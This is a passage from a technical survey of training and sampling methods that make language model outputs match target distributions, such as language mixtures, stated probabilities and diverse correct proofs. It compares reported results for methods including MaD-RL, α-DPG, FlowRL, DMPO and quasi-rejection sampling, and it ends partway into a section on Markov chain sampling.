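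When the model was then trained for correctness alone, it lost the mixture and answered mostly in Chinese on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, in Spanish on the harder MATH problems, and in Python on code. When the target was an even split, every MaD-RL run stayed closer to it than the best correctness-only run.

A harder target gave English and Chinese, or Python and C++, a share of zero and gave the remaining languages equal shares. The table shows the median Jensen–Shannon divergence from this target, in the halved version, and the range of accuracy across both targets.

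| Task | Divergence with L2 | Divergence with reverse KL | Accuracy with MaD-RL | Accuracy, correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.0218 | 0.0064 | 80–84% | 87% |
| MATH | 0.0291 | 0.0065 | 38–45% | 47% |
| CodeContests | 0.0949 | 0.0059 | 32–35% | 38% |

Controlling the languages therefore reduced accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points. Some loss is unavoidable when a target excludes the languages in which the model programs best. The experiments cannot show how much of the loss comes from this, because each model also determined which problems were solved in which language.

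Of the divergences tested, reverse KL came closest to the target in five of the six combinations of task and target. Forward KL did best throughout a separate test, which had no reward for correctness and asked the model to name one of five oceans or similar items. In some runs, a requested category fell below 2% of outputs, and the method then had too few samples to restore it.

### Stating a distribution and failing to sample it

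In MaD-RL, the desired shares are part of the training reward, and users never see them. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) puts them in the prompt instead. A user might describe a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time and ask for one flip. The target q is the distribution the prompt describes, so it changes from prompt to prompt.

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, identified the right family and parameters from such descriptions at least 90% of the time for five of six families of distributions. Yet it gave heads a probability of 67.8% for the coin above. The error lies in the model's probabilities, so sampling from them differently helps little. Adjusting the temperature, a setting that makes all the model's choices more or less random, left 81% of the error even when the best temperature was used for each distribution.

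Since q already sums to one, it is an energy-based model only in the trivial sense that Z equals 1. It covers the possible outcomes, not the wording of the responses. The difficulty also differs from GDC's, because a few lines of code are enough to sample from q, and the aim is to make the language model do it.

Scoring how well a whole group of outputs matches q does not work with GRPO. Every output in the group receives the same score, and subtracting the average leaves zero. Arabi and colleagues therefore reward each output according to its own outcome x:

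2 · ( q(x) − share of x among the other outputs in the group ).

They call this the witness advantage. Before GRPO subtracts the group's mean, it moves the policy, on average, along the gradient that reduces the sum of (π(x) − q(x))² over all outcomes. The advantage is the same as MaD-RL's L2 reward except for the factor of 2 and the exclusion of each output from its own count. If an output counted itself, every outcome would look slightly too frequent, and training would favour policies that concentrate on fewer outcomes.

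Subtracting the group's mean brings back a small bias of this kind. With groups of 64, this bias can move the optimum by at most 0.016 in total variation distance. After training, the model gave heads a probability of 4.1% for the 0.5% coin. That is a large improvement but still about eight times the target, and the bias can explain less than half of the remaining gap of 3.6 percentage points.

The researchers measured the total variation distance between the model's outputs and each target, then subtracted the distance a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws. Training removed 79% of this excess error on the training distributions, excluding one family with many rare outcomes. It removed 67% for new parameters and 36% for families the model had not seen in training.

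Ordinary supervised training on the stated probabilities fitted the training distributions better, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58% to 48%, and its score on a test of following instructions fell from 51% to 28%. The witness advantage left both scores almost unchanged.

A second set of tests is closer to practical use. Training on urn draws and national survey answers removed 80% to 92% of the model's excess error on new prompts of both kinds. It also removed 61% to 72% of the excess error on a task about the book preferences of demographic groups, which was not in the training data. This training run lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points.

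Arabi and colleagues also tried a reward that gives only the sign of the mismatch. It worked about as well except on distributions with many rare outcomes, where the median distance ended at 0.60 instead of 0.10. The size of the reward evidently matters for rare outcomes, and under L2 it is small. For the 0.5% coin, the L2 reward for heads is at most 0.01, however rarely heads appears, while the forward KL reward has no upper limit. MaD-RL's results suggest that forward KL might do better here, although it would be noisier.

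### Proportions taken from reference texts

Developers who have examples of good outputs don't need to choose proportions, because they can take the averages from the examples. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called energy-based fine-tuning. The method computes features φ(x) from the internal activations of a frozen copy of the original model, taken at three depths. The goal is for the model's continuations of each opening passage to have the same average features as the reference continuations.

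The training loss is the squared distance between these two averages. In practice, each opening passage has only one reference continuation y. This does not bias the gradient, because replacing the reference average with the features of a random reference text adds only a constant to the expected loss. The reward for a sampled continuation x is

2·φ(x)·φ(y) − 2·(average of φ(x)·φ(x′) over the other samples x′).

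The first term rewards similarity to the reference, and the second penalises similarity to the model's other samples. If φ only recorded which of several outcomes occurred, the reward would on average equal the witness advantage, with q taken from the reference texts.

The connection to energy-based models that the name suggests depends on a KL penalty, which the experiments leave out. Jelassi and colleagues prove that with this penalty, the best policy is the base model multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of features, as in GDC, with separate weights for each opening passage. Without the penalty, any distribution with the right feature averages is optimal. If the features are rich enough that no two distributions share the same averages, only the distribution of the reference texts is optimal. The researchers conjecture that their features come close to this.

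They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with solutions and tested it on coding benchmarks. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Method | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of 16 | Cross-entropy on held-out solutions | Feature mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
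| Reinforcement learning with unit tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

The model trained with feature matching solved about as many problems as the one trained with reinforcement learning, even though feature matching ran no tests on the code. Reinforcement learning made the model much worse at predicting human-style solutions, whereas feature matching made it better. Feature matching also reached a lower cross-entropy than supervised fine-tuning, which is surprising because supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy directly. The main feature-matching runs included a cross-entropy term, but a version without it also beat supervised fine-tuning, with a cross-entropy of about 0.25.

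These results are good evidence that the training signal works, but only weak evidence that it can control proportions. The method matches thousands of activations that no person selected, and the tests did not measure any specific proportion, such as the percentage of women. The model also wrote only eight tokens at a time during training, although the improvement in feature matching persisted in longer texts.

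### Who chooses the proportions?

Mathematically, any achievable goal can be used. Khalifa and colleagues describe their goals for the four professions as arbitrary, and the even split between five languages in MaD-RL is a convenient test that isn't claimed to be desirable. For the regard scores, Go and colleagues took their goal from the base model's score for Christians. This makes equality between groups the standard, but it also treats that score as correct.

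With energy-based fine-tuning, whoever assembles the reference texts chooses the target proportions, perhaps without noticing. Khalifa and colleagues cite a 2015 count in which women were the subjects of 18.6% of the biographies in English Wikipedia. A model that matched Wikipedia perfectly would therefore write about women far more often than the fine-tuned GPT-2 did (7.4%) and far less often than Khalifa and colleagues wanted with GDC (50%). Any of these shares could be the target, but the first two are measurements of an encyclopedia and a model, while the 50% reflects a view about what a model should write.

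Stating the distribution in the prompt leaves the choice of proportions to the user. This suits a researcher simulating survey answers with known percentages, but it does not help a user who asks for a single biography and has no percentage in mind.

### A correct average can hide wrong answers to particular prompts

Suppose half of a model's users ask for a biography of a nurse and half for a biography of an engineer. If the model writes about women 95% of the time for nurses and 5% of the time for engineers, half of all its biographies are about women. The model meets the overall requirement but still follows the stereotype almost every time.

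Training can correct this imbalance only if it counts outputs separately for each prompt. If it pools all biographies, the share of women already equals the goal, so every distributional reward is zero. If it counts per prompt, the L2 reward for writing about a woman is −0.45 for nurses and +0.45 for engineers. Kulkarni and colleagues describe both ways of counting, and their algorithm counts per prompt. The conditional version of f-DPG also gives each prompt its own target, whereas the disco library uses a single λ for all prompts.

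Evaluation can hide the problem too. For mathematics and code, Kulkarni and colleagues sampled four solutions to each of 200 problems. Their estimate of the unavoidable sampling error, 0.00063 nats, is consistent with pooling all 800 solutions. With four solutions per problem, the error would be more than a hundred times larger. A model that always solved one problem in Hindi and the next in French could therefore score well. Their test with oceans and similar items used groups of 32 answers, and even the best method had a divergence of 0.047, against a sampling error of 0.017. That test used new topics, so its result is not directly comparable with the one for mathematics and code. Arabi and colleagues drew at least 500 samples for each synthetic distribution, which tests the match prompt by prompt.

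Applying one share to every prompt can be just as wrong. Half of all biographies may reasonably be about women, but a request for a biography of Marie Curie should always produce one about a woman. MaD-RL's formulas allow a different target for each prompt, but its experiments used one target for all prompts. Someone would have to supply the separate targets, and training would have to estimate each prompt's share from few outputs. With 16 outputs for a prompt, if the true share of women is 50%, the measured share is typically off by 12.5 points. Pooling the outputs from 64 prompts reduces the error to 1.6 points but makes it impossible to tell which prompts miss their targets.

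## Does matching a target keep reasoning models diverse?

When developers train models for mathematics and code, they usually have no target proportions for the outputs. They use a verifier's score as the reward, typically with an algorithm such as GRPO. This approach is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some models trained this way produce less varied outputs and stop solving problems that the base model solved occasionally.

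Researchers track this with two numbers. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is correct, also called precision. Pass@k, or coverage, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability s,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts, the first model still solves 50% of the problems, but the second solves 99.6%.

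Pass@k measures variety only indirectly. A model that produces one correct proof for each problem and repeats it in every sample scores 100% for any k.

### Filtering with a proof checker

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the filtered target on Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. One accepted proof is enough to prove a theorem, so it makes sense to generate hundreds of attempts and use the checker to find a correct one.

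This target gives probability only to correct proofs and keeps their relative probabilities from the base model, so its pass@1 is 100% on every problem the base model has any chance of solving. Precision and coverage conflict only because the trained policy doesn't match the target exactly.

Their algorithm, α-DPG, fits the policy with the α-divergences described earlier, where α near 0 approaches forward KL and α near 1 approaches reverse KL. As in conditional DPG, the researchers estimate Z for each problem from the policy's own attempts, but they use only four. They keep the estimate at or above 0.0001, cap the pseudo-reward at 10, and subtract the average pseudo-reward of the other attempts at the same problem.

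Such a small sample limits what training can do for rare proofs, because the method can distinguish between two correct proofs only when it samples both together. Suppose Z is estimated from the same four attempts. If only one is correct, Z equals a quarter of that proof's ratio a(x)/π(x), so the estimate of p(x)/π(x) is 4 whether the policy produces the proof too rarely or too often. If two are correct and their ratios a(x)/π(x) are 1 and 9, the estimates are 0.4 and 3.6, so training favours the proof that the policy underproduces.

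In an ablation, the researchers instead computed Z in advance from 128 base-model attempts per problem and found no clear advantage. This is to be expected at high α, where all correct proofs get nearly the same pseudo-reward regardless of Z.

### Results along the frontier

Kruszewski and colleagues started with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on Lean code. They used about 10,000 problems known to be solvable and kept 200 of them for testing. Each training run had 200 steps with 512 proofs per step, and the final test used 256 attempts per problem.

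Most baselines were reinforcement learning algorithms without a KL penalty, including GRPO, ReMax and GPG. Three others were designed to preserve diversity: GRPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a method with a rank bonus that gives more credit to less likely proofs, and pass@k training, which rewards the policy for succeeding at least once in a group of attempts.

The last column measures how varied the lemmas in the proofs were, as an entropy in nats.

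| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Lemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% | 4.27 |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| GRPO with rank bonus | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| ReMax | 69.5% | 84.5% | 2.92 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 3.16 |
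| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% | 2.54 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% | 2.69 |

Within 256 attempts, plain GRPO solved 162 of the 200 problems, the base model solved 173, and α-DPG with α = 0.25 solved 177. The base model overtook GRPO at about 16 attempts. The 15-problem gap between α-DPG and GRPO is large enough to take seriously, and so is the drop in lemma entropy. The base model's entropy was equivalent to using about 63 equally common lemmas, compared with 48 for α-DPG and 13 for GRPO. These counts cover all candidate proofs, so some of the base model's extra variety may lie in failed attempts.

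The lead over the competing diversity-preserving methods is much less certain. Pass@k training solved 175 problems and GRPO with β = 0.1 solved 174, so the best α-DPG model is ahead by two or three. Even if it differed from the GRPO model on only three problems and solved all three, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.25. Coverage was also 86.0% at α = 0.96, 81.5% at 0.97 and 83.5% at 0.98, which suggests noise of several percentage points.

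To see what happened to rare successes, the researchers sorted problems by how often each model solved them. Training with GRPO or with α-DPG at α = 0.999 made many medium-difficulty problems easy, but many hard ones became unsolved. With α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolved. That model solved four more problems than the base model overall, so it must have solved seven that the base model did not. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a problem with a success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts.

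### FlowRL: learning Z with a network

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, start from the target

P(x) = a(x) · exp(15 · r̂(x)),

where r̂(x) is the reward minus the average reward of the group of answers to the same prompt, divided by the group's standard deviation. Apart from this rescaling, it is the target of KL-penalised RL with β = 1/15. A small neural network reads the prompt and predicts ln Z, and training minimises the squared error

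( ln Z + ln π(x) − ln a(x) − 15 · r̂(x) )².

If this error is zero for every text, the policy equals the target. The loss comes from generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss's average gradient points in the same direction as the reverse KL's. The learned Z then acts only as a baseline. In its basic form, FlowRL is therefore another way to train towards the usual reverse-KL optimum.

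The version they tested has a different optimum. Answers can run to 8,000 tokens, and the sum of so many log-probabilities made the gradients explode, so Zhu and colleagues divide ln π(x) and ln a(x) by the answer's length |x|. The error is now zero when

ln( π(x)/a(x) ) = |x| · ( 15 · r̂(x) − ln Z ).

Longer correct answers therefore get a larger boost. Suppose the base model can give two correct answers, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 2,000, each with a probability of 10%, and everything else is wrong. If the target multiplies the probability of the short answer by u, it multiplies that of the long one by u². Wrong answers become negligible, so 0.1u + 0.1u² ≈ 1 and u ≈ 2.7. The short answer ends up with 27% and the long one with 73%. The target preserves the base model's ratio between a rare correct answer and a common one only if the two are equally long.

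On six mathematics benchmarks, FlowRL raised the average single-attempt accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B to 35.6%, compared with 32.5% for GRPO and 32.0% for PPO. With the 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL reached 48.4%, GRPO 38.3% and PPO 43.3%. The gains were uneven, and on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, the 7B model scored 10 points lower with FlowRL than with GRPO.

These gains are in precision. The only coverage results come from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where FlowRL scored 56.3% on pass@16 and PPO scored 54.5%. FlowRL led by slightly more in single-attempt accuracy (37.4% to 35.1%), so greater accuracy alone could explain its better coverage.

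Zhu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the diversity of answers to problems from AIME, a harder competition. FlowRL's score was nearly double PPO's. But even the larger FlowRL model answered fewer than a quarter of these problems correctly, so most of the variety was probably among wrong answers.

One ablation suggests that training details matter as much as the target. Like GRPO, FlowRL reuses answers from a slightly older policy, and it corrects for this with clipped importance weights. Without the correction, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below GRPO's.

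### DMPO: a target within each group

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, want the mass-covering behaviour of forward KL without having to estimate Z over all texts. Their method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), considers only the eight answers sampled for a prompt. The target share of answer i within the group is

exp(r_i/τ) / Σⱼ exp(r_j/τ), with τ = 1/15.

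The policy's share has the same form, with the answer's average log-probability per token in place of r_i/τ. The matching loss is the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares. Li and colleagues double it and add it to the GRPO loss. They prefer squared differences to forward KL because their gradient stays bounded when the policy assigns very little probability to an answer.

The base model does not appear in this target, and all the experiments set the KL penalty to zero. When a common and a rare answer in the same group have equal rewards, their target shares are equal, so the matching term favours the rare one if its average token probability is lower. This can only happen if the policy samples the rare answer, and an answer with a probability of 1% appears in only 7.7% of groups of eight.

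Two answers can also have equal shares but very different frequencies. Suppose each has an average token probability of 0.9, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 200. Their shares are equal, yet the policy produces the shorter one about 38,000 times as often. Li and colleagues claim that a policy with zero matching loss samples answers in proportion to exp(r/τ), but this does not follow from a loss based on per-token averages.

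Li and colleagues tested DMPO on optimisation problems such as finding a short tour through a set of cities. The success rate is the share of solutions that are valid, and the quality ratio compares each solution with one from a standard heuristic program, counting invalid solutions as zero. They argue that a collapsed policy will find valid but mediocre solutions. Because the reward depends on quality, these tasks test whether a model finds better answers more than whether it preserves equally good ones.

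On a visual version of the benchmark, DMPO had a quality ratio of 43.1% and a success rate of 61.9%, compared with 38.4% and 55.7% for GRPO. On a text version, DMPO's quality ratio was 43.9% and GRPO's was 40.1%. DMPO also averaged 44.5% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for GRPO.

A test with repeated sampling comes closest to measuring coverage. With 16 attempts, DMPO's quality ratio on the visual benchmark was 58.3% and GRPO's was 51.9%. With one attempt, DMPO scored only 25.9% on the same test, which is hard to reconcile with its 43.1% in the main comparison. DMPO's policy had lower entropy than GRPO's during training. Li and colleagues interpret this as confident use of several strategies, but a policy concentrated on a few better solutions would also have lower entropy.

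Their ablations show that the matching term is not enough by itself. Without the GRPO loss, it reached a quality ratio of 38.5%, about the same as GRPO alone. The combination of the two also depends on its settings. Halving the matching term's weight lowered the ratio to 40.0%, and reducing τ from 1/15 to 1/20 lowered it to 38.2%, which removed the whole advantage over GRPO.

### Inverse probability scaling: changing the reward

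*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* blames the objective of maximising average reward. The analysis concerns outcomes, meaning final results that many different texts may share. It assumes that the policy has one adjustable number per outcome, whose exponential determines the outcome's probability, and that training follows the exact gradient. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i and A_i its reward minus the average reward. Then

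rate of change of ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i·A_i − p_j·A_j.

As long as the policy still makes mistakes, two correct outcomes with equal rewards have the same positive A. The more common one therefore gains probability relative to the other simply because the policy samples it more often.

Suppose the policy starts with a 9% chance of one correct outcome, a 1% chance of another and a 90% chance of a single wrong one. By the time the error rate has fallen to 10%, the ratio between the two correct outcomes has risen from 9:1 to about 73:1. At an error rate of 1%, it is about 240:1. This growing imbalance could explain why trained models lose correct answers that the KL-penalised target would keep.

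The paper's claim that collapse is inevitable under any optimisation algorithm is too strong. Natural-gradient methods change ln p_i in proportion to A_i at each step, so outcomes with equal rewards keep their ratio of 9:1. The drift therefore depends on the update rule as well as the objective.

The remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's current probability, giving r(o)/p(o), so that a rare correct outcome becomes as common as a frequent one with the same reward. The paper presents this as a correction to the reward rather than a way to fit an explicit target. But r(o)/p(o) is the pseudo-reward P(x)/π(x) from DPG, with outcomes in place of texts and the reward as the score, so the method lowers the forward KL from a target proportional to the reward. The language-model experiments also include a KL penalty, which pulls the policy partly back towards the pretrained model.

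The method estimates p(o) by counting outcomes in a GRPO group. If 8 of 16 answers give outcome A and one gives B, each A answer gets a reward of 2 and the B answer gets 16, so both outcomes get the same total reward. A floor on the estimated probability prevents extreme rewards.

Counting outcomes works only if they recur. If each of 16 different proofs counts as its own outcome, every correct proof gets a reward of 16, and GRPO's rescaling cancels the effect. When the outcome is the final number in a mathematics problem, all correct solutions share it, so the method doesn't protect alternative derivations.

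HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with several valid answers, suits the method well. A program can list all the valid answers, such as every causal graph consistent with some observations. The recovery rate is the share of valid answers that the model finds, so it counts distinct correct answers, unlike pass@k. The table gives results for Gemma-3 4B, a small open model.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
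|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are by far the largest gains in coverage from any of the four methods. But the problems are small and synthetic, with at most 50 test cases per task. The comparison also omits the untrained model, so we cannot tell how much diversity the method preserved and how much it created.

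In an ablation on causal graphs, the gain depended on group size. With groups of four, the recovery rate was 17.6%, barely above GRPO's. The best result used groups of 16 and a floor of 0.2. With that floor, every outcome that makes up less than a fifth of the group gets the same fivefold reward, so the best setting applies only part of the theoretical correction.

### Do the gains survive against better-tuned rivals?

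A KL penalty is the simplest alternative, and the Lean experiments suggest it preserves most of the coverage. GRPO with β = 0.1 was within 1.5 points of α-DPG with α = 0.25 on both measures. Kruszewski and colleagues report 13 settings of α but only this one strong penalty. Intermediate values of β might produce a similar frontier.

The penalised model was also far from its own target. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy would solve a problem 99.6% of the time even if the base model solved it only 1% of the time, but the trained policy had a pass@1 of 60.7%. It may therefore have high coverage only because it moved little from the base model. The same could be true of α-DPG at low α, which had a pass@1 of 62.0%.

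There is less evidence on entropy bonuses, which reward a policy for keeping its choices random. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a model using GRPO with such a bonus, but they reported only reward and entropy during training, not pass@k. The study of inverse probability scaling added an entropy bonus to both GRPO and FlowRL in a grid world with four equally good regions. Both still collapsed to one region, while inverse probability scaling found all four. In a second grid, 35 paths led to one outcome and 7 to another with the same reward. GRPO with the bonus learned to choose the first outcome almost every time. These tests show that an entropy bonus can fail to prevent collapse, but the researchers did not report trying different bonus strengths, and a grid world is much simpler than a language model.

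The other comparisons do not settle the question. Li and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero for every method, but they included two versions of pass@k training. Both had lower quality ratios (33.3% and 34.8%) than GRPO, although one had a slightly higher success rate than DMPO. Zhu and colleagues tuned FlowRL's reward coefficient but used standard recipes for the methods they compared it with.

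FlowRL has had the most independent testing of the four, because both 2026 papers used it as a rival.

| Test | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, original 7B experiment | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| Mathematics, DMPO experiment | 42.5% | 40.2% |
| Visual optimisation, quality ratio | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| HypoSpace, causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| HypoSpace, three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 26.9% |
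| HypoSpace, logical expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% |

In the five later tests, FlowRL scored below GRPO in three and above it by about a point or less in two. This does not refute the original result, because the models and training data differed and researchers have little reason to tune a rival method carefully. The same caution applies to the better results that α-DPG, DMPO and inverse probability scaling show in their own papers, and none of those papers compares the three methods with one another.

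## Can the target be sampled without relying on training alone?

A trained policy usually still produces some texts that its target forbids. Eikema and colleagues tested a policy trained with the distributional policy gradient (DPG) to use "amazing" in every text, but the word appeared in only 63% of them. More training may raise that share, but it can't reach 100%, because a standard language model gives every token some probability. Developers can close the gap at generation time by drawing several candidates and using the score P(x) to decide which to keep.

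### Rejection sampling

A filtered target can be sampled exactly by drawing from the base model until a text passes the test. Each sample takes 1/Z draws on average, where Z is the probability that a base-model text passes. If the test requires a word that appears in one base-model text in a thousand, the average is 1,000 draws, but 37% of samples need more than 1,000 and 5% need more than 3,000.

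Rejection sampling is hard to improve on when the original model often meets the requirement. In the code experiment with GPT-Neo, about 40% of the original model's functions compiled. If that rate were the same for every prompt, rejection sampling would produce exact samples from the target with an average of 2.5 draws per function and no training. Training with conditional DPG raised the share that compiled to only about 65%.

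If the target has an exponential factor, the sampler accepts each text x with probability P(x)/(M·a(x)), where M is the largest value of P(x)/a(x). When half of the biographies should be about women, M is 12.5, so the sampler keeps every biography of a woman and 8% of the others. It needs an average of 6.8 draws per accepted biography.

### Quasi-rejection sampling

A policy π trained towards the target produces acceptable texts far more often than the base model, so it should make a better proposal distribution. But rejection sampling requires an upper bound on P(x)/π(x), and nobody knows one, because the policy may give some permitted text a probability a million times too low.

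Eikema and colleagues remove this requirement with quasi-rejection sampling. The user picks any positive number M (they write β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty) and a proposal q. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a text x from q.
2. Compute the ratio P(x)/q(x).
3. Accept x with probability min(1, P(x)/(M·q(x))), and otherwise discard it.

On each attempt, the chance of drawing and accepting x is q(x) · min(1, P(x)/(M·q(x))), which equals min(P(x), M·q(x))/M. The accepted texts therefore follow a distribution p_M proportional to min(P(x), M·q(x)). Texts whose ratio P(x)/q(x) is at most M appear in the right proportions to one another, while texts with higher ratios appear too rarely relative to these.

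Suppose the proposal in the four-text world is the policy that gives "she sings" a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three texts 0.1. The ratios for the target built for singing are then 5, 3, 2 and 0.86.

| M | Draws per output | Total variation distance from target | Upper bound on distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.325 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.098 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |

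The algorithm accepts everything at M = 0.5, so it reproduces the proposal, and it becomes ordinary rejection sampling at M = 5. The bound in the last column comes from a theorem in the same paper, which shows that the distance is at most the total probability the target assigns to texts whose ratio exceeds M. This probability shrinks to zero as M grows, provided the proposal can produce every text to which the target gives nonzero probability.

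Users can estimate the distance as well as bound it. They draw N texts from q, compute the ratios w_j = P(x_j)/q(x_j), and average them to estimate Z. The average of min(w_j, M) estimates Z_M, the sum of the capped scores. Then

acceptance rate = Z_M/M,

total variation distance ≈ ½ · average of | w_j/Z − min(w_j, M)/Z_M |.

The same ratios work for every M, so one batch is enough to estimate the whole trade-off between speed and accuracy. Like all importance sampling estimates, these miss any group of texts that the proposal never produced.

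### How close does it get?

Eikema and colleagues used DPG-trained policies as proposals for two of the targets from the GPT-2 experiments. The table gives the measured shares and estimated distances.

| Draws per output | "Amazing": texts with the word | Distance | Scientists, half women: about science | About women | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (policy alone) | 63% | not given | 69% | 28% | not given |
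| 10 | 100% | 0.17 | 99.8% | 44% | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.01 | 99.8% | 49% | 0.02 |

Samples from a distribution very close to the target were 49% about women, so the target was nearly right. The trained policy reached only 28% because training failed to match the target.

Ordinary rejection sampling from the base model would do better than the bottom row. In these experiments, 0.14% of the base model's biographies were about women scientists and 1.8% were about scientists of any gender. Rejection sampling would keep all the women scientists and about 8% of the other scientists, which takes roughly 360 draws per output and is exact. The trained policy is therefore worth using as a proposal at ten draws, where it needs far fewer draws than rejection sampling, but not at a thousand. It can help more with "Wikileaks", which the base model uses about once in 10,000 texts. There it reached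 a very low distance from the target with fewer draws than rejection sampling would need.

A prompted language model can replace the trained policy as the source of proposals. Eikema and colleagues tried five prompts with GPT-2, including "Here is what I know about Wikileaks:". Prompting needs no training, but the prompts varied in quality and none did as well as the DPG policy.

The method works badly when the proposal is poor. In a paraphrasing test, the target was GPT-2 filtered for sentences similar in meaning to a given one, and the proposal translated the sentence into German and back. Even with 100,000 draws per output, the estimated distance from the target was 0.20 for one sentence and 0.42 for another, though near zero for a third. The translation model could also choose only from its 30 most likely tokens at each step, so no value of M would let the method produce a permitted paraphrase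 that needed any other token.

The disco library implements the whole procedure in a few lines of Python. A user loads a model, writes a function that checks for "amazing", and calls `constrain` to define the target. One object then trains a policy with DPG, and another runs quasi-rejection sampling from it. In Kruszewski and colleagues' example, training with batches of 4,096 texts produced a policy with a divergence of 1.47 nats from the target and "amazing" in 57% of its texts. Quasi-rejection sampling then kept one text in ten, all containing the word, and reduced the divergence to 0.08 nats. Policies trained with small batches also used "amazing" often, but they had moved much further from the target. The share of compliant texts therefore poorly predicted how good a proposal a policy would make.

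### Guaranteed generation

If M is close to zero, quasi-rejection sampling accepts every text that passes the filter. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) uses this case in its method, GUARD, which trains a policy towards the filtered target and then samples from it until a text passes. Every output passes the filter, but the relative probabilities of permitted texts only approximate those in the target.

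They justify the filtering step with a theorem about the limits of training. The theorem assumes P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. It states that there is a base model and a filter, both fast to compute, for which no fast autoregressive model matches the filtered target. The proof uses the earlier example of logical formulas followed by true-or-false values. The target can begin with a given formula only if that formula has a solution, so a fast autoregressive model of the target could be used to determine quickly whether a solution exists.

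The theorem covers only worst cases. For simple requirements, such as including a certain word, Kim and colleagues know of no exact method and doubt that one exists.

Forcing compliance during generation approximates the target poorly. If a developer bans the word "malaria" by setting its probability to zero at each step, the model will still write "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" as often as before and then have to finish the sentence another way. The target would make such openings rarer. Kim and colleagues measured a similar distortion with a sampler that added "amazing" as the thirtieth and last token whenever the word had not yet appeared. The forward KL from the target to this sampler was 6.06 nats, compared with 0.63 for GUARD.

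The policy's forward KL, KL(p‖π), limits both the number of draws that simple filtering needs and the error that remains. As shown earlier, it equals −ln π(A) plus the divergence left after filtering, where π(A) is the share of the policy's texts that pass. The average number of draws per output is 1/π(A), so the first term is the logarithm of that number. Neither term can be negative, so lowering KL(p‖π) tightens the limit on both. For the policy in the disco example, the 1.47 nats split into 0.56 for the first term and 0.91 for the second. Simple filtering would therefore take an average of 1.75 draws per output and end 0.91 nats from the target, compared with ten draws and 0.08 nats for quasi-rejection sampling.

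Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on two tasks. In the first, Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, had to include the word "amazing" in 30-token texts. In the second, a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories had to end a story with a very happy sentence after a sad opening.

| Task | Base model: share that passes | GUARD: share that passes | Draws per output, before and after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
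| "Amazing" | 0.23% | 41.6% | 435 → 2.4 | about 180 times |
| Happy ending | 0.5% | 30.6% | 200 → 3.3 | about 60 times |

To avoid the early shortage of successes in DPG, they first prompted the model with "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'", drew 10,000 texts, and fine-tuned on those that contained the word. They then switched to DPG. With the same total number of training samples, this gave better results than fine-tuning on texts filtered from the base model's output.

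Prompting and filtering without training produced compliant texts quickly, but their distribution was far from the target. The word "amazing" tended to appear near the start of the texts. They were also more repetitive, with a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.156, compared with 0.040 for GUARD and 0.032 for exact samples from the target.

### Markov chains

Markov chain methods revise a text instead of discarding it. Given a current text x, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm draws a new text x′ from a proposal q(x′ | x) and moves to it with probability

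min( 1, P(x′)·q(x | x′) / (P(x)·q(x′ | x)) ).

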